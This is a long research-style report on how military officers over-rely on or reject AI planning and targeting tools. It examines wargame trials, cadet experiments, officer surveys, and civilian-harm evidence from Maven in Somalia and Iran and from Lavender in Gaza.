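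A commander who sees only part of the list may miss the rarer idea. Ten plans drawn at random from the 300 have a 71 percent chance of including no boat crossing. If the software instead shows the ten highest-scoring plans, and the scoring favors bridges, boat crossings will never appear.

The effective number depends on how someone sorts the plans. Sorting by time of attack might give five types, while sorting by crossing point gives two. The number also doesn't account for quality, so a staff could raise it by adding a foolish plan. And it can't show whether the 300 plans leave out a type, such as waiting a day for the river to fall.

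Having many similar plans can also be useful. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refueling, jamming and reconnaissance. If a tanker breaks down, a near-copy of the chosen plan that doesn't need the tanker is more useful than a very different plan. Because a commander needs variety when choosing an approach and close alternatives when carrying it out, a single long list may not serve either purpose well.

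### Trials in colleges and headquarters

Officers who have tried language models in planning describe very different experiences.

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe watching a team of staff officers adopt a flawed AI plan at the US Army War College in July 2025. The team was playing a wargame set in the Pacific and could use Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o. The players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked sound but didn't account for resource limits. The players discovered the problem about 30 minutes into the game, and one still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay."

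In an exercise earlier that month, students had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf, who describe their evidence as anecdotal, conclude that such models cannot, by design, reason about unprecedented situations. One omission by a model that is now old can't establish that, and the students made the same omission. The students also settled on a much less aggressive policy than the model had first recommended, so its suggestion didn't determine theirs.

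The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model in four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found from surveys and usage data that students used it mostly during mission analysis and much less when writing and comparing plans. One artillery officer was more willing to use it when acting as a supply or information planner than when working in his own field. Students often preferred asking each other to asking the model. The model could do little to narrow their plans because they rarely used it to write or compare them, but they also gained little from it at that step.

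Planners at US Forces Japan used models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on real work. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Marine planner Denzel (2026) describes asking the models to define the headquarters' roles. Each answer was orderly and convincing but put one role above the others in a way that didn't fit. After comparing where the answers failed, the planners advised the commander to keep three separate roles instead of forcing them into one scheme.

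Denzel mainly worries that a well-organized plan can hide the fact that a decision still has to be made. A model asked for a campaign plan might give five objectives equal weight when the force has enough aircraft for only two. The plan looks complete, so the staff may brief it without asking the commander which two matter most. Staffs could write plans like this before AI, but it took days of argument, during which someone was likely to ask.

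A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI to draft orders but not to propose courses of action. Three of its officers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe a training exercise in Louisiana in which people wrote every course of action at a map. The lead planner then talked through the chosen plan for 20 minutes, and AI tools turned the recording into a draft order in another 30 minutes. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the officers consider much faster than usual.

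The drafts contained errors that could have killed people. The tools named the wrong units, reversed the order of the map lines that control an advance, and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these mistakes because they checked everything, which they could do partly because they had written the plan themselves and knew what the order should contain. A staff checking a plan that the software had also written would have less to compare it with.

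The timing of the model's advice may explain some of the differences between these accounts. The War College team asked for a plan early and then had trouble abandoning it, whereas the brigade developed its own plan first. This fits what happened with the flight planner. But the groups also differed in experience, time and models, and none of the four accounts compares similar teams with and without a suggestion. Most of the authors took part in the events or helped run them.

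### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to have people sketch a plan before they see the software's. Wilcox and Metcalf advise officers to think about a problem before asking a model about it, and Chapa and Cantu recommend that planners compare their own analysis with the model's at every stage. In the flight experiment, a pilot who had drawn a route past the storm would have had reason to question a suggestion that passed closer to it. A pilot who had drawn the slower southern route from Oakland could have discovered the northern one.

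Smith and colleagues didn't test this order. It also takes time, and people can become attached to their own first idea just as they can to a computer's. A five-minute sketch might be a reasonable compromise when the staff has an hour. With two minutes left, a commander may have to take the software's best plan and check only its most dangerous assumption.

Smith and colleagues suggest instead that the computer show the best route of each type, such as one north of a storm and one south. People would then have to look at the data to choose between them. In the river example, the commander would see one bridge plan and one boat plan instead of ten bridge plans. The commander would also have much less to read, and reading was a real drawback in the CAE and Dstl experiment. But people might still fixate on the alternatives they are shown and fail to notice that both are poor.

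Denzel would also ask for several versions of a plan, but mainly to find out where each one fails. He warns that some plans only appear to differ. A staff could test this by asking what each plan gives up. If they all protect the supply road and leave the eastern flank weak, they share the same priority. The commander can then decide whether that priority is right.

A third approach is to have people write the plan and the software criticize it. The brigade's executive officer asked an AI tool for difficult questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and took them to a staff meeting. If the software asks a pointless question, it wastes a minute of the staff's time, which is less harmful than writing a flawed plan that may go to the troops.

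Software that criticizes too much could produce the same cry-wolf effect as frequent alarms. In the tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, though, models mostly failed by leaving things out, and they were especially weak at anticipating future decisions. So a staff can't assume its plan has no gaps just because the software raises no objections.

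## When do officers follow a tool, and when do they reject it?

Automation bias includes errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission is a failure to act because an automated system raised no alert. A staff may be making this error when it assumes its plan is sound because the software flagged no problems. An error of commission is acting on an automated output that is wrong. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting an automated output that should have been relied on.

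People can die when officers follow a tool that is wrong or reject one that is right. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado acted on the system's wrong label for the aircraft, while officers on the Vincennes believed a colleague over a correct altitude reading.

### When following a tool is right

An officer who nearly always agrees with a tool isn't necessarily biased, because the tool may nearly always be right. Imagine three officers who each sort 100 aircraft into friendly and hostile, using a tool that is right about 90 of them:

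| Officer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90 |
| Often overrules it | 75 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 80 |
| Overrules it rarely but well | 88 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 94 |

The officer who often overrules the tool catches half of its errors but does worse than the one who never questions it. If r is the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice the officer accepts, and b the share of wrong advice the officer accepts, the share of correct final answers is

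r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b).

When 90% of a tool's advice is right (r = 0.9), accepting one percentage point more of the right advice adds 0.9 points to the officer's accuracy, while accepting one point less of the wrong advice adds only 0.1. With an accurate tool, rejecting right advice is therefore the more harmful habit if all errors do equal harm. In war they rarely do, so a commander might reasonably demand more evidence before accepting "hostile" than before accepting "friendly", even if this lowers overall accuracy.

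Commanders also seldom know how accurate a tool is in the place where they are using it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking whether the tool has a well-defined task, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its users understand its output. A program that works out what a sniper can see from a given point has a narrow task that developers can test. A model that learned to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may fail in Germany, where the landscape looks different. An officer can trust the program and doubt the model without being inconsistent.

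### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how readily future officers and civilians change their minds in response to a tool's advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took an aircraft-identification test. The director of their compulsory international relations course had invited 529 cadets and offered very few bonus points for taking part. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had taken the same test in 2022 as part of a larger survey in nine countries.

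Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the remaining rounds, they received no advice and could not change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. They randomized whether the advice was right, so advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others.

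| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Advice from an AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They responded to how much testing the adviser had supposedly had, but not significantly to whether it was a machine. Neither factor had a significant effect on the public. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it couldn't help anyone in this experiment, and in a real headquarters it would help only if the claims about testing were true.

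Elsewhere in the paper, the summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues don't explain why the two sets of figures differ. The higher figures leave out the rounds without advice, but including those rounds would lower them only to about 12 and 20 percent. In both sets, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 percent as often as the public, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

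### Right advice and wrong advice

Cadets may have changed their answers less often because they resisted bad advice or because they ignored good advice. To find out which, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages appear to count all such rounds, including those in which the advice was right and couldn't have misled anyone. In a separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

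The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues found it in 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, and concluded that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to automation bias. But these figures seem to include people who had no reason to change their answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should be about 524 easier rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to have included all such rounds, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet. If so, anyone who kept a correct first answer after receiving matching AI advice would be counted as averse.

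A rough correction is possible if we assume that the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds. Cadets then switched to the right answer in about 11 of every 100 rounds with correct advice. They identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly during practice. At that rate, they would have started with the wrong answer in 23 of the 100 rounds and rejected the correct advice in 12 of those 23, or about half. The public scored 52 percent during practice and switched to the right answer in about 10 of every 100 rounds with correct advice. They would have started with the wrong answer in 48 rounds and rejected the correct advice in 38 of those 48, or about 80 percent.

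By this estimate, cadets were better than the public at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. But the estimate assumes that people were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice. If time pressure lowered the cadets' accuracy to 60 percent, they would have rejected correct advice in 29 of 40 cases, or 73 percent, and most of the difference from the public would disappear. The published figures are not enough to determine whether the two groups differed in aversion.

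### From cadet to commander

The public's practice score is close to chance. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer, so some of the gap between the groups may come from the cadets' greater skill at the task. A difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. They acknowledge that wider exposure to AI tools since 2022 explains some of the cadets' higher scores for AI knowledge and experience. Young civilians tested in 2025 might have been more wary of AI's mistakes, or more used to taking its advice. The public group came from nine countries, so nationality could explain some of the difference.

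Defense One (2026) took the results as a reassuring sign that cadets "can be trained" to be suitably skeptical. Kahn and colleagues think this is likely but say they can't prove it. Nobody gave AI training to some cadets and withheld it from others, and West Point may attract or select people who were already harder to sway.

The cadets' task was very different from a commander's. They judged one picture in a few seconds, and mistakes had no consequences for them. A commander often has more time, can ask questions, and receives advice that several officers have already endorsed. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with sergeants, other services, and officers in the middle and late stages of their careers. Their experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants couldn't change an answer unless they had received advice.

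### The nine-country study

In the larger survey behind the comparison, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

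Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 percent for people with the highest scores.

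Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They think people with no background in AI distrust it, people with a little background trust it too much, and people with a lot of background trust it about the right amount. This is plausible, but the curve shows only how often people changed their answers, not whether they were right to. Horowitz and Kahn describe the group at 20 percent as averse to AI and the group at 16 percent as well calibrated, even though the 16 percent group followed it less. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

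Other results suggest that people take advice from AI and humans for much the same reasons. Participants were more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, by 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and 4.1 points when it was a human. Hearing that the adviser had been through extensive testing added 1.7 points for an AI and 1.6 for a human. People followed a well-tested human slightly more than a well-tested algorithm, but preferred the algorithm if the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect an untrained person to make more mistakes than an unfinished program.

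A two-hour introduction to AI might therefore move some officers from distrust to overconfidence. The survey can't confirm this, because it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they learned.

### What senior officers say they trust

Surveys of senior officers reach people who are more likely to command, but they measure stated trust instead of behavior. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate the officers from whom the military chooses its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a war against a major power and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, regulation, independence from human control and effect on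 casualties.

Officers' trust in AI rose with its precision, averaging 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 when precision was moderate, 0.62 when it was substantial and 0.70 when it was at its maximum. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when people kept some control over it and when international rules governed its use. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

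These preferences make sense, and they don't suggest that senior officers accept whatever a machine recommends. But the descriptions also included how many civilians the technology would harm and how many soldiers it would save, which a commander doesn't yet know when deciding whether to follow a recommendation.

In November 2023, Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. Lushenko writes in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* that these cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if the systems contributed a lot to the mission. Commanders might therefore be harder to persuade than the cadets at West Point.

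Officers' stated trust in a tool might also not match how they respond to it. The West Point cadets and the public reported almost the same average trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but responded very differently to its advice. In the adjusted analysis, a person's trust score didn't significantly predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

### Approving a strike

Israeli soldiers showed a clearer preference for human advice when deciding whether to attack. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that the military uses for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Schneier (2026) reproduces the paper's abstract in *AI for Military Support*.

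In one study, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information removed the gap. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that the researchers found no automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

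The study is large and used serving personnel, which makes it strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines. The gap shows that they treated the AI and the human officers differently, but not that they were wrong to hesitate over the AI. They might instead have been too quick to trust the officers. Approving more AI-recommended strikes after reading an explanation is an improvement only if those strikes are justified.

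*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2025) suggests several reasons people prefer human judgment, including a wish to stay in control, moral discomfort with decisions by algorithms, and a belief that human experts know things that algorithms can't. Moral discomfort could explain why Israeli soldiers distinguished between human and machine sources when civilians were at risk, while West Point cadets identifying aircraft did not. But this is only a guess, because the experiments differed in so many ways.

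### Deciding whether to shoot

Australian officer cadets appeared to ignore AI labels altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each cadet watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The stranger carried either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or camera. Cadets could click to shoot, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

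Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated the output of a computer-vision system. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones made a significant difference to whether cadets chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on their own eyes, partly because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

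Ignoring the labels kept cadets from being misled by wrong ones, but it also meant they missed the help that correct ones could have given them. In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. If the researchers' statistical model is an ordinary logistic regression, its coefficients imply that even in the clearer footage, cadets chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only 29 percent when it was a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. These figures cast doubt on Dobos and colleagues' description of the right decision in their scenarios as fairly obvious.

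The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Even in the most precise of the four sets of results, correct labels could have raised the odds of a right decision by about 50 percent or lowered them by about a third, compared with the average for all clips in that set.

### Information or recommendations

The Australian labels only described what was on the screen, whereas the Israeli system supported a specific decision to strike. Neither experiment compared the two approaches. The closest military evidence comes from the Navy's response-manager experiment, in which shortening the list of possible responses changed officers' orders more than highlighting the recommended ones did.

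In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang (2024) made a more direct comparison between two kinds of support, testing 32 professional civilian pilots who had to decide where to divert a flight. One recommended an airport once an emergency began. The other, called continuous support, helped pilots assess their surroundings throughout the flight and made no recommendation.

A recommendation encourages people to reason backward, starting from the answer and looking for reasons to accept or reject it. Continuous support is meant to help them build an answer from the facts. *Beyond Recommendations* reports that continuous support helped pilots think about matters outside the system's limits. The pilots also decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, perhaps because they already understood the situation when the recommendation arrived. But continuous support could lose its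 benefit if something disrupted the pilots' reasoning.

This is similar to the earlier flight-planning experiment, in which pilots who drew their own routes looked more closely at the risks. It suggests keeping a commander's display of fuel, weather and enemy movements in use before a crisis and adding recommendations later. It is uncertain whether that would work, since airline pilots have reliable instruments and no enemy trying to deceive them.

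### What makes reliance go up or down

A tool's accuracy can make its rare errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is partly a reasonable response to experience, since checking a tool's next answer seems like a waste of time after it has been right 500 times in a row. A more accurate tool can still lead to fewer mistakes overall. If a tool is right 99 percent of the time, an officer who misses all its errors will be wrong 1 percent of the time. If a tool is right 90 percent of the time, an officer who accepts all its correct advice and catches half its errors will be wrong 5 percent of the time.

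People tend to rely on a tool more when their workload is heavier. MIT's strike planners used automation more when new orders left them only 90 seconds, and participants in the nine-country survey changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. They also did this when the adviser was human, so some of what looks like deference to a machine may be what people do when they are unsure.

More skilled people tend to rely less on a tool. In the nine-country survey, people who did better in the practice rounds were slightly less likely to change their answers. Skilled officers can reject more advice with less risk because their own judgment is better, but they can also become too confident in it. The Australian cadets had trained on shooting scenarios but still appear to have shot most of the people holding cameras.

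Explanations removed the Israeli soldiers' bias against the AI system. But Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. These findings are compatible if explanations mainly make people more willing to accept advice, which helps users who trust a good tool too little and harms users who trust a bad one too much. An explanation that lets users check the advice, such as the photograph behind a label, should be more useful than one that only makes the advice sound reasonable.

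The effect of accountability is less clear, because none of the military experiments above varied who would take the blame. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people avoid guilt by letting a machine share the blame. An officer who expects to answer personally for a mistake might check the tool more carefully. But if superiors punish officers for overruling the software and not for following it, accountability could produce automation bias.

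*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another. Likewise, the results of these experiments may not apply to other types of tools. Cadets who resist a wrong aircraft label might still accept a bad campaign plan, because checking a plan takes much longer than comparing an aircraft's tail with a picture.

### Training and other remedies

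Adding detail to a recommendation has stronger evidence behind it than most other remedies, because the Israeli team tested it on military personnel. The added detail reduced aversion, but this doesn't show that it would reduce automation bias. To reduce that bias, Romeo and Conti, in their review, favor designs that make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A tool could prompt an officer to confirm an aircraft's altitude from the original radar data before accepting a "hostile" label. This takes time, so a designer would probably reserve it for decisions that can't be undone.

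The Australian experiment suggests that simply telling people a tool makes mistakes may lead them to disregard its correct labels as well as its incorrect ones. All of the cadets received this warning, so the study can't isolate its effect. A more useful warning might describe the conditions in which the tool fails. For example, the tool might identify rifles reliably in daylight but confuse them with cameras in poor light.

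Training could teach the same lesson through practice, which the Patriot crew lacked. Officers would use a tool on cases with known answers, including some that it gets wrong, then see which advice they should have accepted. Seeing only the tool's failures would probably teach them to distrust it, just as a demonstration of its successes would teach them to trust it. The West Point results are encouraging for training in general, but they don't show which part of the cadets' education helped, if any did.

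*Trust in AI*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, argues that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer enough to create confidence in military AI. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) recommends placing an officer responsible for AI in military units to spread knowledge, record flaws and user mistakes, and report them to higher authorities. The armed forces already do something similar for other accidents. A commander could use such records to see how often a tool has failed in similar conditions. The records would reveal algorithm aversion only if they also included cases in which an officer rejected advice that turned out to be right, which are easy to overlook if nothing bad happened.

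International statements have focused on automation bias. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make informed judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft text from a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" that bias as far as possible. Kahn and colleagues argue that militaries may need separate measures against algorithm aversion, because reducing one problem doesn't automatically reduce the other.

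## What has happened when AI targeting systems were used in war?

Armed forces rarely publish which targeting decisions were right or how long people took to make them, both of which researchers can establish in an experiment. Accounts of the best-known cases of AI targeting, in Somalia, Gaza and Iran, therefore rely largely on journalists, monitoring groups and unnamed officials. In each case it matters what the tool showed, who checked it and for how long, what other options the commander could see, and what happened to the people at the target.

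### Somalia

In December 2017, US special forces at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia received Project Maven's computer-vision models, which picked out people and vehicles in video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, takes this date from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, which should have helped the models there.

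Maven's early models could perform very badly in unfamiliar places. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the investigation, reports that Manson put the first generation's detection accuracy below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These figures aren't specific to Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

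The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of Maven's detections led to an attack in Somalia, who checked them, how long that took or whether anyone suggested waiting. Shabibi could only compare all alleged US strikes in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after:

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
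| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in deaths goes with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed

153 × 25/64 ≈ 60 civilians.

That accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 go with the higher death toll per strike.

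The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weaker. The rate rose from 1 in 7 (about 9 of 64 strikes) to 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153), but if the risk per strike had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

### Why the rise doesn't identify a cause

A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate Maven's effect in Somalia because much else changed there in 2017. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more. These changes could have produced more strikes, or riskier ones, even without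 Maven.

Maven may still have contributed, since its goals included finding more targets and speeding up their approval. The new rules may also have increased its effect. An analyst who spotted twice as many armed men under the old rules might seldom have had permission to attack them, but looser rules could have allowed strikes on the same men. Totals for the whole country can't separate Maven's effect from that of the rules.

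The counts also have limits. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived data page, notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. That year falls inside the second period, so a difference in methods could affect the comparison. The same page estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The two minimums in the newer analysis add up to 104 in only four years, probably because it includes alleged strikes that the archived total leaves out.

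*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation, argues that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the totals, although harm might have risen even more without Maven. The investigation doesn't claim that Maven caused the rise.

US Africa Command, which announced many of the strikes, has disputed higher counts for years. In April 2018, it reported that a strike near the town of El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, and called them its first confirmed civilian casualties in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2019). The Intercept (2020) reported that the command was reassessing several earlier strikes because of Airwars's findings, but that it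 rejected some other claims.

Palantir responded to the 2026 investigation by calling Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article included no reply from the Pentagon.

### A vehicle at Barisha

In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. During the raid, most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers driving home from an olive press.

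On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. But the detection couldn't show who was inside, and because the observers had missed the vehicle, they probably had little idea where it had come from. The raiding team was about 300 meters away, so the commander may have thought there was no time to find out.

Without the alert, the men might have driven past unnoticed. The case links Maven to civilian harm more directly than the totals from Somalia do, but the military disputes that civilians were harmed. It rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

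The same alert could have saved lives if the vehicle had been carrying armed men toward the compound. Judging whether such alerts help overall would require knowing how many of the vehicles they revealed were hostile.

### Gaza

Israel has used two AI tools to recommend targets in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and Gospel recommends buildings and other structures.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that a reviewer might spend about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. They also said the army knew that about 10 percent of the names were wrong, which would be about 3,700 of 37,000.

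The Israeli military disputed this description. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

In their paper on West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports. Citing later journalism, they write that the claim of reviews lasting only seconds was "likely incorrect". In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

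The two accounts might partly describe different stages. A reviewer could have spent 20 seconds confirming a name, and other officers could later have spent much longer assessing the person's location and the danger to neighbors. Or the 20 seconds could have been most of the human review in some units but not in others. Time records would settle this, but neither side has published any.

Longer checks would have been feasible. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,170 hours at 10 minutes each. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour days could finish the longer checks in 26 days. An army at war might object to the delay, but the army, not the software, would be choosing speed over checking.

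### Who sets the threshold?

An invented example shows what it means for commanders to set the confidence level. Suppose a model gives a large number of people a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to be militants, and a commander decides how high a score puts someone on the list:

| Lowest score on the list | People listed | Militants among them | People wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|
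| 0.9 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 4,300 | 1,700 |

The model is the same in every row, but lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the list six times as long and puts 34 times as many people on it by mistake. This supports Kahn and colleagues' point that blaming the software can hide a decision that people made.

But the software affects the result too. Its developers decide which past cases count as examples of a militant. A commander can weigh the last column only if someone has measured it, and in a war nobody knows the true numbers. The model also makes the lowest threshold much more practical, because a staff working by hand couldn't produce a list of 6,000 people nearly as quickly.

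Little is publicly known about which alternatives, such as watching the person for longer, reviewers saw next to a name. The systems' effect on civilians is also unknown, because although the war has killed tens of thousands of people, no public record shows which strikes began with a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel. The experiments with Israeli personnel described earlier can't show how reviewers behaved when they had a long list and a superior waiting.

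### Maven in the war with Iran

US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Kahn and colleagues, citing Manson's reporting, write that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. They partly credit AI decision support for the US military's ability to attack thousands of targets in a short time.

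EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports a similar figure from a Bloomberg investigation. Work on lists of proposed targets took hours in earlier conflicts but minutes with Maven.

These savings concern collecting information and building lists. They don't show how long anyone spent checking a site before approving an attack on it.

Kahn and colleagues write that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, and that 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. The number of people also fell roughly a hundredfold, so the figure may describe a saving in staff more than in time.

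### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a US attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reported at least 175 and attributed the strike to a US "targeting error".

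The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out an errant missile and spillover from an attack on a nearby Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, and the administration has not directly accepted responsibility for the strike.

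If the mission is right, the missiles hit the building that US forces had aimed at, but those forces were wrong about the building.

People involved in the Pentagon's internal review gave Bloomberg an explanation, which EconoTimes relays:

- Military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
- Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day.
- Some Central Command personnel placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.
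- Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about their team's role.

In this account, people made the decision. Bloomberg didn't report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, but this was his own assessment, not a finding.

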